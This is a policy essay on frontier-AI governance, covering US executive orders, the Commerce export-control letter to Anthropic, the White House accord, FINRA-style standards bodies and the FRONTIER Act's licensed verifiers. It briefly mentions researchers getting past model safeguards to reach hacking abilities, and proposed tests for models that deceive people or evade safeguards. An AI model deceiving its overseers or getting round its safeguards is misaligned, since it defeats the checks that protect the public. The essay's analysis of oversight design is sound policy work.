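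Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had voluntarily submitted models to the Commerce Department's centre for testing before the order. The order added a formal route and brought in the NSA, but it included no penalty for developers that do not take part. It also specified that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

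An order also lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it. The second Trump administration revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). A developer deciding how much to invest in a testing relationship has to allow for a similar reversal after the next election.

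Biden's order had gone further in one respect. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety test results. A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argued that existing national-security laws give no obvious basis for making a developer submit a model. That may be right about submitting models, but Biden's order shows that a president willing to interpret an old statute broadly can demand information about them.

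### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department relied on a broad reading of a different statute. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

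The letter was an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

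To borrow a power in this way is to apply the words of an old law to a problem its drafters did not have in mind. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge away from foreign rivals. Mayer Brown describes several ways in which the letter departed from past practice:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce that rule.
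- Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, it had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would grant power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.
- The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

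The government and the company also disagreed about the danger. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, another US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) countered that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not check either account.

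Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the government had assessed the models itself and that Commerce's testing centre was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that a letter of this kind did not need the review by other departments that a licence application goes through. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone.

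On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. By then Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, had asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge American agencies. An opponent therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. Since 2024, however, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes a stretched reading riskier for the government.

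No judge ruled on these issues. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own lawyers. A government can use a power meant for another purpose for a few weeks and withdraw the measure before a court decides whether that use was lawful, leaving the government free to try again.

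Even if the letter was lawful, export control is poorly suited to AI safety. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American user would have kept access, including any criminals who knew how to bypass the safeguards. The letter gave Commerce no general power to demand a safety framework or an incident report. It also would not have stopped Anthropic from running a dangerous model internally with American staff.

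It did give the government leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they ignored the June order's voluntary route. On the day of the second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. Whatever its motives, a government request carries more weight with a developer when a rival has just lost its best products overnight.

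The best defence of the letter is that Congress had given the government no better tool. If officials believe that a model on sale can help people break into computer systems, they cannot reasonably wait years for a statute. That justifies a short emergency measure, but not permanent oversight by letter. Mayer Brown suggests a fairer version in which Commerce publishes the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer knows the limit in advance. Anthropic went further in its statement objecting to the directive, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

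### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary accord of 29 September includes an independent external auditor, which the California legislature dropped from SB 53. The auditor is one of four "layers" that six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) accepted. The others are technical controls on models in training and in use, an internal team that checks those controls, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

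In one page, these companies promised more than California's statute requires of them. Promising an audit is much easier when nobody can punish a company for skipping it. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023.

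The administration added deadlines on 3 December, after members of its AI task force met the signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have 31 days before the target date for that meeting. Its controls may not be working until the end of that period, so the first reviews will probably cover plans more than results.

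No official body has a clear duty to check compliance with the accord. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, nothing the administration had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Its leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff, CBS News reported, so it depends entirely on their support. The task force was involved in setting the timetable at the December meeting, but the published deadlines came with no penalties.

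The force may matter more for its recommendations. Crowell & Moring cite reports that it will produce a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from 4 October, the study is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. Clayton, the force's head, has said that it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the banks. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so any legislation the study proposed would have to overcome his opposition.

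Even a voluntary promise can have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an independent audit would risk enforcement action. The commission's chairman is one of the force's leaders, although that doesn't mean he will bring such a case. Companies that honour the accord also face a legal risk, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Unlike an informal agreement, a statute could protect joint safety work from such claims.

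### The British debate over a bill

The United Kingdom still relies on a voluntary arrangement, although Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That autumn, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the government was drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, into a body at arm's length from ministers. Labour had still not kept its promise by the summer of 2026, when Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged Andy Burnham, the Labour politician, to do so. Existing policy leaves each sector's regulator to control how people use AI, and the institute still has no statutory powers.

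Both papers favour keeping the institute itself out of regulation. The Tony Blair Institute recommended giving it a statute and independence, but no regulatory powers, because companies trust it as a technical body and would stop trusting it if it could punish them. As a warning, it cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which an earlier government planned to make independent but never did. The paper judged that this made the centre less effective.

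The Tony Blair Institute and Ritchie differ over whether Britain needs a separate regulator now. In 2024 the Institute thought one might eventually be necessary, but considered the risks from existing models too limited to justify a restrictive regime. That assessment of the risks is less convincing now. Ritchie points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in 2026 and led the Chancellor to tell banks to prepare for a major security event.

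Ritchie's main argument is that the institute can warn a developer about a danger it finds in testing but cannot make the developer respond. Companies cooperate partly because they get a useful free service. They may cooperate less as models become more dangerous, because a warning from the institute could make it harder for a developer to defend itself against a later negligence claim. Regulation may also be more efficient, because one regulator could require each developer to make its model resistant to misuse, which would be simpler than asking thousands of businesses to guard against the same weakness.

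One objection is that companies would tell the institute less if a regulator might hear of it. To address this, Ritchie proposes separate bodies with strict limits on what they share. This would preserve some candour, but the regulator would have to rediscover problems the institute already knew about, unless the limits had an exception for severe danger.

Another objection is that Britain would gain little by restricting models made abroad. A pandemic caused by an American model would still cross the border, and Britain might have blocked a model that could help find a cure. Ritchie replies that attack is easier than defence for the worst biological threats, so access to the model might not help much. He adds that a national rule works against local harms, such as a chatbot that holds sexual conversations with children.

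The export-control episode supports Ritchie's case less than it first appears to. British users lost access to Fable 5 because of an American decision, which Ritchie presents as a failure of sovereignty. But a British regulator could not have ordered Anthropic to break American law by restoring access. It could set conditions for models offered in Britain, which is a reason to have one, but it could not guarantee supply.

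### Preemption of state laws

Unlike a British or EU statute, an American state statute can be overridden by Congress. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces, or "preempts", state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also preempt state laws expressly. A federal law may set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not.

A president cannot override state AI laws by executive order, because an order to officials is not a federal statute. Trump's December 2025 order therefore directed agencies to challenge those laws (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). To win, the challengers must show that Colorado's law violates an existing federal law or the Constitution. Each state law requires a separate case,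 and the state can keep enforcing its law unless a judge blocks it.

Congress could settle the matter with a single statute. In March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard, and a bipartisan draft in early June would have temporarily preempted certain state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal for federal duties. Crowell & Moring describes it as covering internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, much like the accord and the state laws. Representative Trahan has been rewriting the bill, so its final terms remain open.

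| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What developers would face federally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | None directly; agencies challenge the laws in court | No new duties |
| June 2026 discussion draft | Would displace certain laws for a time | A federal governance framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Risk management, governance and independent evaluation |
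| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; Obernolte had not accepted the changes |

Supporters of federal preemption have a reasonable case. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a developer that must send different reports to California, New York and Illinois spends money on paperwork without making anyone safer. A federal regulator could also use classified information about cyber and biological threats, which state officials generally cannot see.

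Opponents answer that the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, and that Congress has not yet enacted a substitute. If Congress displaced those laws and passed only H.R. 9363, the country would have a testing centre with a secure legal basis but no body able to enforce safety duties written for frontier developers.

The disagreement is partly about timing, which a bill can deal with. If preemption began on the day the president signed, but the federal duties began 18 months later, once the regulator had hired staff and written rules, developers would in between have neither state nor federal duties in the areas Congress had taken over. A safer clause would keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies, and revive it if the federal law expires. Without the revival provision, a federal regulator with a five-year sunset clause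 could disappear while the ban on state rules stayed in place.

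## Choosing the institution: government office, industry body or licensed private verifiers

Any regime for frontier AI needs someone to set standards, inspect companies, pay for the inspections and punish companies that break the rules. A single government body can do all of this, or a law can divide the work among a government department, an industry organisation and private firms.

| Arrangement and example | Who sets standards | Who inspects | Who pays | Who can punish |
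|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office in a ministry (EU AI Office) | The office or its parent department | Its own staff | Mostly taxpayers | The department, or a court at the government's request |
| Independent commission (US Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC) | Commissioners, by vote | Its own staff | Taxpayers or industry fees | The commission and the courts |
| Existing sector regulators (US Federal Trade Commission, FTC) | Each regulator, under older laws | Each regulator, in its own field | Mostly taxpayers | Each regulator and the courts |
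| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA) | The organisation, with government approval | Its own examiners | Member companies | The organisation, with an appeal to the government |
| Licensed private verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Government sets the goal; verifiers propose methods | The verifier | The developer under assessment | The government, in court |

An office in a ministry is the simplest to set up because it can use its parent department's lawyers and budget. Its inspectors don't depend on the companies for their pay, but it answers to a minister or president who may not want it to act. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the Department of Transportation. The new agency would have the power to block a model's release from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

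An independent commission has several members, often from both parties, who serve fixed terms. This makes sudden policy changes less likely, but a commission that decides by vote may be slow in an emergency. In the United States, creating one requires a statute.

The Trump administration has mostly relied on existing enforcers. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to compel testimony from executives. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These agencies already have investigators and legal powers, so they can start at once. But they mostly act after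 something has gone wrong, and neither is responsible for testing models before release.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses securities professionals. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, so they can't escape the rules by leaving.

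FINRA's authority comes from the SEC, the government commission that approves its rules and can discipline it. If a broker cheats a client, FINRA can investigate, hold a hearing, and fine or suspend the broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the market might face a similar challenge.

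An industry-funded body is attractive for AI mainly because it can pay more than a civil service salary and does not need a new appropriation from Congress every year. The danger is that its members come to control it. FINRA's main safeguard has been a rule that public members must outnumber industry members on its board. The rule dates from a 1996 SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). Whatever the SEC decides, a legislator who copies FINRA should put the composition of the board in the statute, so that a regulator cannot change it at the members' request.

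FINRA also has thousands of members, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If fees were equal, each of 3,000 firms would provide about 0.03% of the budget, while each of six developers would provide about 17%, enough to make a threat to withhold it serious. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

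### Hassabis's proposal for a Standards Body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American "Standards Body" for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes Hassabis's proposal for a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that concern national security.

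At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It would consult developers on the first tests, but later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

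Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to foreign and openly released models too. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests) instead of by training computation. This would catch a very capable model that took little computation to train, and it is workable because the review happens after the model is finished. The approach does much less about models that a company uses only internally. For example, a review before public release might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test.

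Starting voluntarily is well justified, because a government that blocks a model for failing a test may be acting arbitrarily if nobody knows whether the test measures real danger. But Hassabis did not name anyone to decide when the tests are good enough, or set a date for the decision. A developer could praise the scheme for years while arguing that the tests still needed work. A statute could prevent this by making passing compulsory from a set date unless the government finds the tests unreliable.

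Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the idea was gaining support.

### Objections to an AI version of FINRA

Two former government AI officials and a policy specialist wrote the most detailed response, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). They accepted that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but identified five problems its designers would have to solve.

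The first was independence. They compared a body funded by the companies it judges to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps, but they warned of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

An AI safety body would face a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had. A test that shows how a model can break into a power grid is also useful to an attacker, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took over the work to protect it, the public would learn little about the results, but a body that avoided classified subjects might miss the most dangerous abilities.

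Nguyen and colleagues doubted that allied governments would accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They also thought the American public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The polls show that people do worry about these issues.

Examiners' independence is also of little use if a company can decide what they see. Access to unreleased models currently depends on confidentiality agreements that developers negotiate separately for each release. Most people qualified to test such models work for the developers.

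Their last objection, that there is no settled science of measuring what a frontier model can do, may be the hardest to answer. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, which then can't be used to tell them apart, and many published results omit the margin of error. A certificate issued in March may also be wrong by June if the developer has changed the model.

Nguyen and colleagues would respond by separating three jobs that Hassabis would give largely to one body:

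| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define "safe" and "tested" | A standards process outside the companies' control | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | The developers |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil-rights group | Not fully specified |

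They would also have a developer sign a multiyear agreement to provide both money and access, including access to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. A small group with security clearances would pass threat intelligence to the people designing the tests but would not write the tests itself. Early certificates would cover a company's testing and monitoring procedures, which change more slowly than its models.

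This is a better design than a single industry-funded body, because the companies could not use their money to influence the definition of safety. It does not fully remove their influence over the evaluators, who will still care about the next agreement if the companies' multiyear payments support them. The plan also gives nobody the power to punish a developer, so it would need a regulator alongside it.

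### What became of the White House version

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the White House was studying something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies unhappy with sudden government interventions, such as the export-control letter to Anthropic in June. The reporters' sources could not yet say how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would run. The SEC's role was also unclear, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies.

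The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk then separately raised concerns with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the three worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. Trump did not agree to set up the body, and announced the voluntary accord instead at the end of September.

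The plan failed partly because the industry was divided. A self-regulatory organisation needs its members' money and cooperation, so a few large companies can damage it more than they could a government office. Even if Trump had signed the order, it could probably have created only the voluntary stage. FINRA can compel brokers because a statute requires them to join, but no existing statute clearly requires AI developers to join such a body.

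### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, proposes a different model, in which private firms carry out inspections and the government handles licensing and punishment. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's rewrite may change the details below.

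A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs). A firm applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for getting problems fixed. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding the plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry.

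Each "very large" frontier developer would then have to hire a licensed IVO of its choice. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The IVO then gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrow and protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

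It has to report at least every six months. Its task goes beyond checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which is the subject of a separate annual audit. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. After each report, the bill sets a timetable:

| Time after the report | Step |
|---|---|
| Same day | The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time |
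| Within 14 days | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections |
| Within 7 more days | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| Within 30 days in total | The developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

As the last step, an IVO may refer violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

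The standard is a cost-benefit test, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic damage. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that no verifier yet knows how to measure with any precision. The test also allows more danger from a model that is expected to bring more profit or medical progress.

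The bill is weakest after an IVO finds a problem. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misleading the Under Secretary, but the verification section sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction. A developer could apparently reject the recommendation, report honestly that it had done so, and release the model, unless the licensing rules made the correction mandatory or the Secretary issued an emergency order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to a company with a strong incentive to release it.

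ARI also warns that the market for verifiers will take years to develop, and the bill's deadlines support this. The rules may take 180 days. If the first licence follows six months later, developers then have a year to hire an IVO, and the first report may take another six months, for a total of about two and a half years. According to ARI, the annual audits would start after one year, but the ban on comparable state laws would apply immediately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the ban's targets.

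California legislators had already considered related ideas. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their conduct.

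SB 813 offered developers legal protection as a reward, which a company with something to hide could forgo. The FRONTIER Act instead imposes a duty on developers and gives the legal protection to the verifier. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but with protection this broad, fear of a lawsuit will do little to make them careful.

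### The theory of regulatory markets

The idea behind independent verification organisations (IVOs) comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2019 they proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the result, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

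This addresses a weakness of government offices, which tend to write detailed rules and revise them slowly. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that the bill uses specialists' expertise and leaves Commerce to set the licensing criteria.

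The case for licensing private regulators is strongest where results are frequent and easy to count. With self-driving cars, for example, a government could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients after a year. Catastrophes from frontier AI will hopefully be very rare, so even a bad verifier's clients may not have one.

Imagine two verifiers, each with three clients. Under the strict one, each client has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe every year. Under the lax one, the chance is 2%. Over five years, each verifier oversees 15 client-years, and the chance of no catastrophe is:

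- strict verifier: 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 93%
- lax verifier: 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74%

If an official had no idea which verifier was strict and then saw that one of them had a clean record, the probability that it was the strict one would rise only from 50% to about 56% (0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.74)). The catastrophe might happen before the official had enough evidence to tell which verifier was strict.

The government therefore has to judge verifiers by their work, and needs its own experts to do that. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This requirement should discourage leniency, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness,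 which would make the important ones harder to spot.

### When the developer pays the assessor

Before 2008, a bank that created a mortgage security usually chose the agency that would rate it and paid the fee. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the bank's next security to a competitor. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this "issuer-pays" model the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

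The developer that hires an IVO is in much the same position as the bank. Suppose a company has inadequate safeguards and each of three honest verifiers would miss the problem 20% of the time. If the government assigned one verifier at random, the company would pass 20% of the time. If the company could learn all three opinions in advance and choose the most favorable, it would pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent. If they all used the same tests, the company would gain less from shopping around.

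The FRONTIER Act removes part of the problem by requiring that the Under Secretary get each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot hide a bad one. But the developer can still talk to several IVOs before choosing, and it can replace a strict one when the contract ends. Because there are so few very large developers, losing one client could cost an IVO a third or half of its income. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry.

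The bill forbids a developer to make payment for the annual compliance audit depend on the result. It has no equivalent ban for IVOs, even though their judgements matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Congress could extend the ban to IVOs with one sentence.

A stronger remedy is to take the choice of assessor away from the company. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the readings checked. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

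The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about a safety framework, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The experiment is still good evidence that the payment system affects what auditors report. In the United States, the Under Secretary could assign IVOs from the licensed list and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers could no longer choose a verifier that understood their systems, but they could ask the Under Secretary to replace one that was incompetent or had a conflict of interest.

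### The case against a dedicated regulator

Some critics reject all of these designs because they think existing law is enough. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said in September that product-liability law and anti-fraud measures are largely sufficient for AI models at this time, Hindustan Times reported. The advantage of these laws is that they apply to every company and judges can adapt them to new facts, without anyone having to predict which models will be dangerous.

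The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because the company cannot pay for damage far greater than its own value. A victim also has to prove what caused the harm, using records that the developer may hold. A regulator can ask for those records before anyone is hurt.

A second complaint is that regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. Vice President Vance said the industry's requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The worry is reasonable, particularly for Hassabis's body, whose first tests would come from consultation with the leading developers. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act's verification duty, which exempts any company below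 $5 billion in revenue. Some critics also have their own interests. Meta competes with the companies that would gain influence, and Nvidia sells chips to developers who would buy fewer in a slowdown.

After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that competes with more expensive American ones, Sacks also argued that America is "tying itself in knots" while China catches up. A regulator could apply the same rules to Chinese models offered in the United States, but it could not slow their development in China. How much a regulator would hurt American companies depends on its design. A review of up to 30 days before release is a modest delay, but an open-ended power to withhold approval could do serious damage.

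Wallsten (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, arguing that nobody yet has the concepts needed to regulate AI development well. Wallsten notes that "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, and warns that premature rules could push investment and talent in an unproductive direction that is hard to reverse. Wallsten recommends an independent research institute, modeled on RAND's early work on nuclear strategy, with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year.

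Yet Wallsten does not trust the companies to govern themselves. The paper notes that Anthropic dropped a central safety commitment in February 2026 under competitive pressure. It also cites a 2025 assessment of seven leading AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which the best overall grade was a C+. Finally, it reports the political economist Steven Callander's argument that policymakers need time to learn about a new industry, but the industry uses the same time to gain political power, so waiting for better knowledge can mean losing the chance to act on it.

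The research institute would not need access to the companies' models, so it could not discover what those models can do. A regulator could, and its early findings would supply some of the evidence that Wallsten says is missing. The objection applies most strongly to detailed technical rules, such as a fixed score that every model must achieve, and much less to duties to report incidents and open records to inspectors, which a legislature can justify even while unsure which dangers matter most.

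## Writing the scope, duties and powers into law

Whichever institution a legislature chooses, the statute must specify which companies it covers, what they must do, what information the regulator can see, when it can intervene and what the penalties are for a breach. Drafters have two detailed texts to work from. The EU AI Act's rules for GPAI models are already in force. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a House bill, and Representative Trahan is rewriting it, but the July text shows how such a law might work and where its wording can cause problems.

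### Who the law covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the American bill's duties would not. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, whereas the American Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

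The bill adds the computation used for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to that of the original run, so a developer can't avoid the law by building on someone else's model. Read literally, this may be too broad, because a start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adapts it for a few hundred dollars could count as a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computation.

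Another option is to define frontier models by what they can do. Draft text from Sen. Warner (2026) covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Under any test of ability, a developer could not tell before training whether the law would apply. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department consult developers and outside experts, then decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers would then know whether a model was covered, but only after Commerce had noticed it.

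The July text of the FRONTIER Act also contains drafting errors. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to a threshold in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. A judge would probably work out that this means the twelfth definition. The definition of an affiliate could cause more trouble, because it mentions control "through an intermediary" but omits direct control. A developer owned directly by a large technology company might argue that its parent's revenue does not count towards the thresholds. Fixing these errors before the bill passes would be easy and would avoid expensive legal disputes later.

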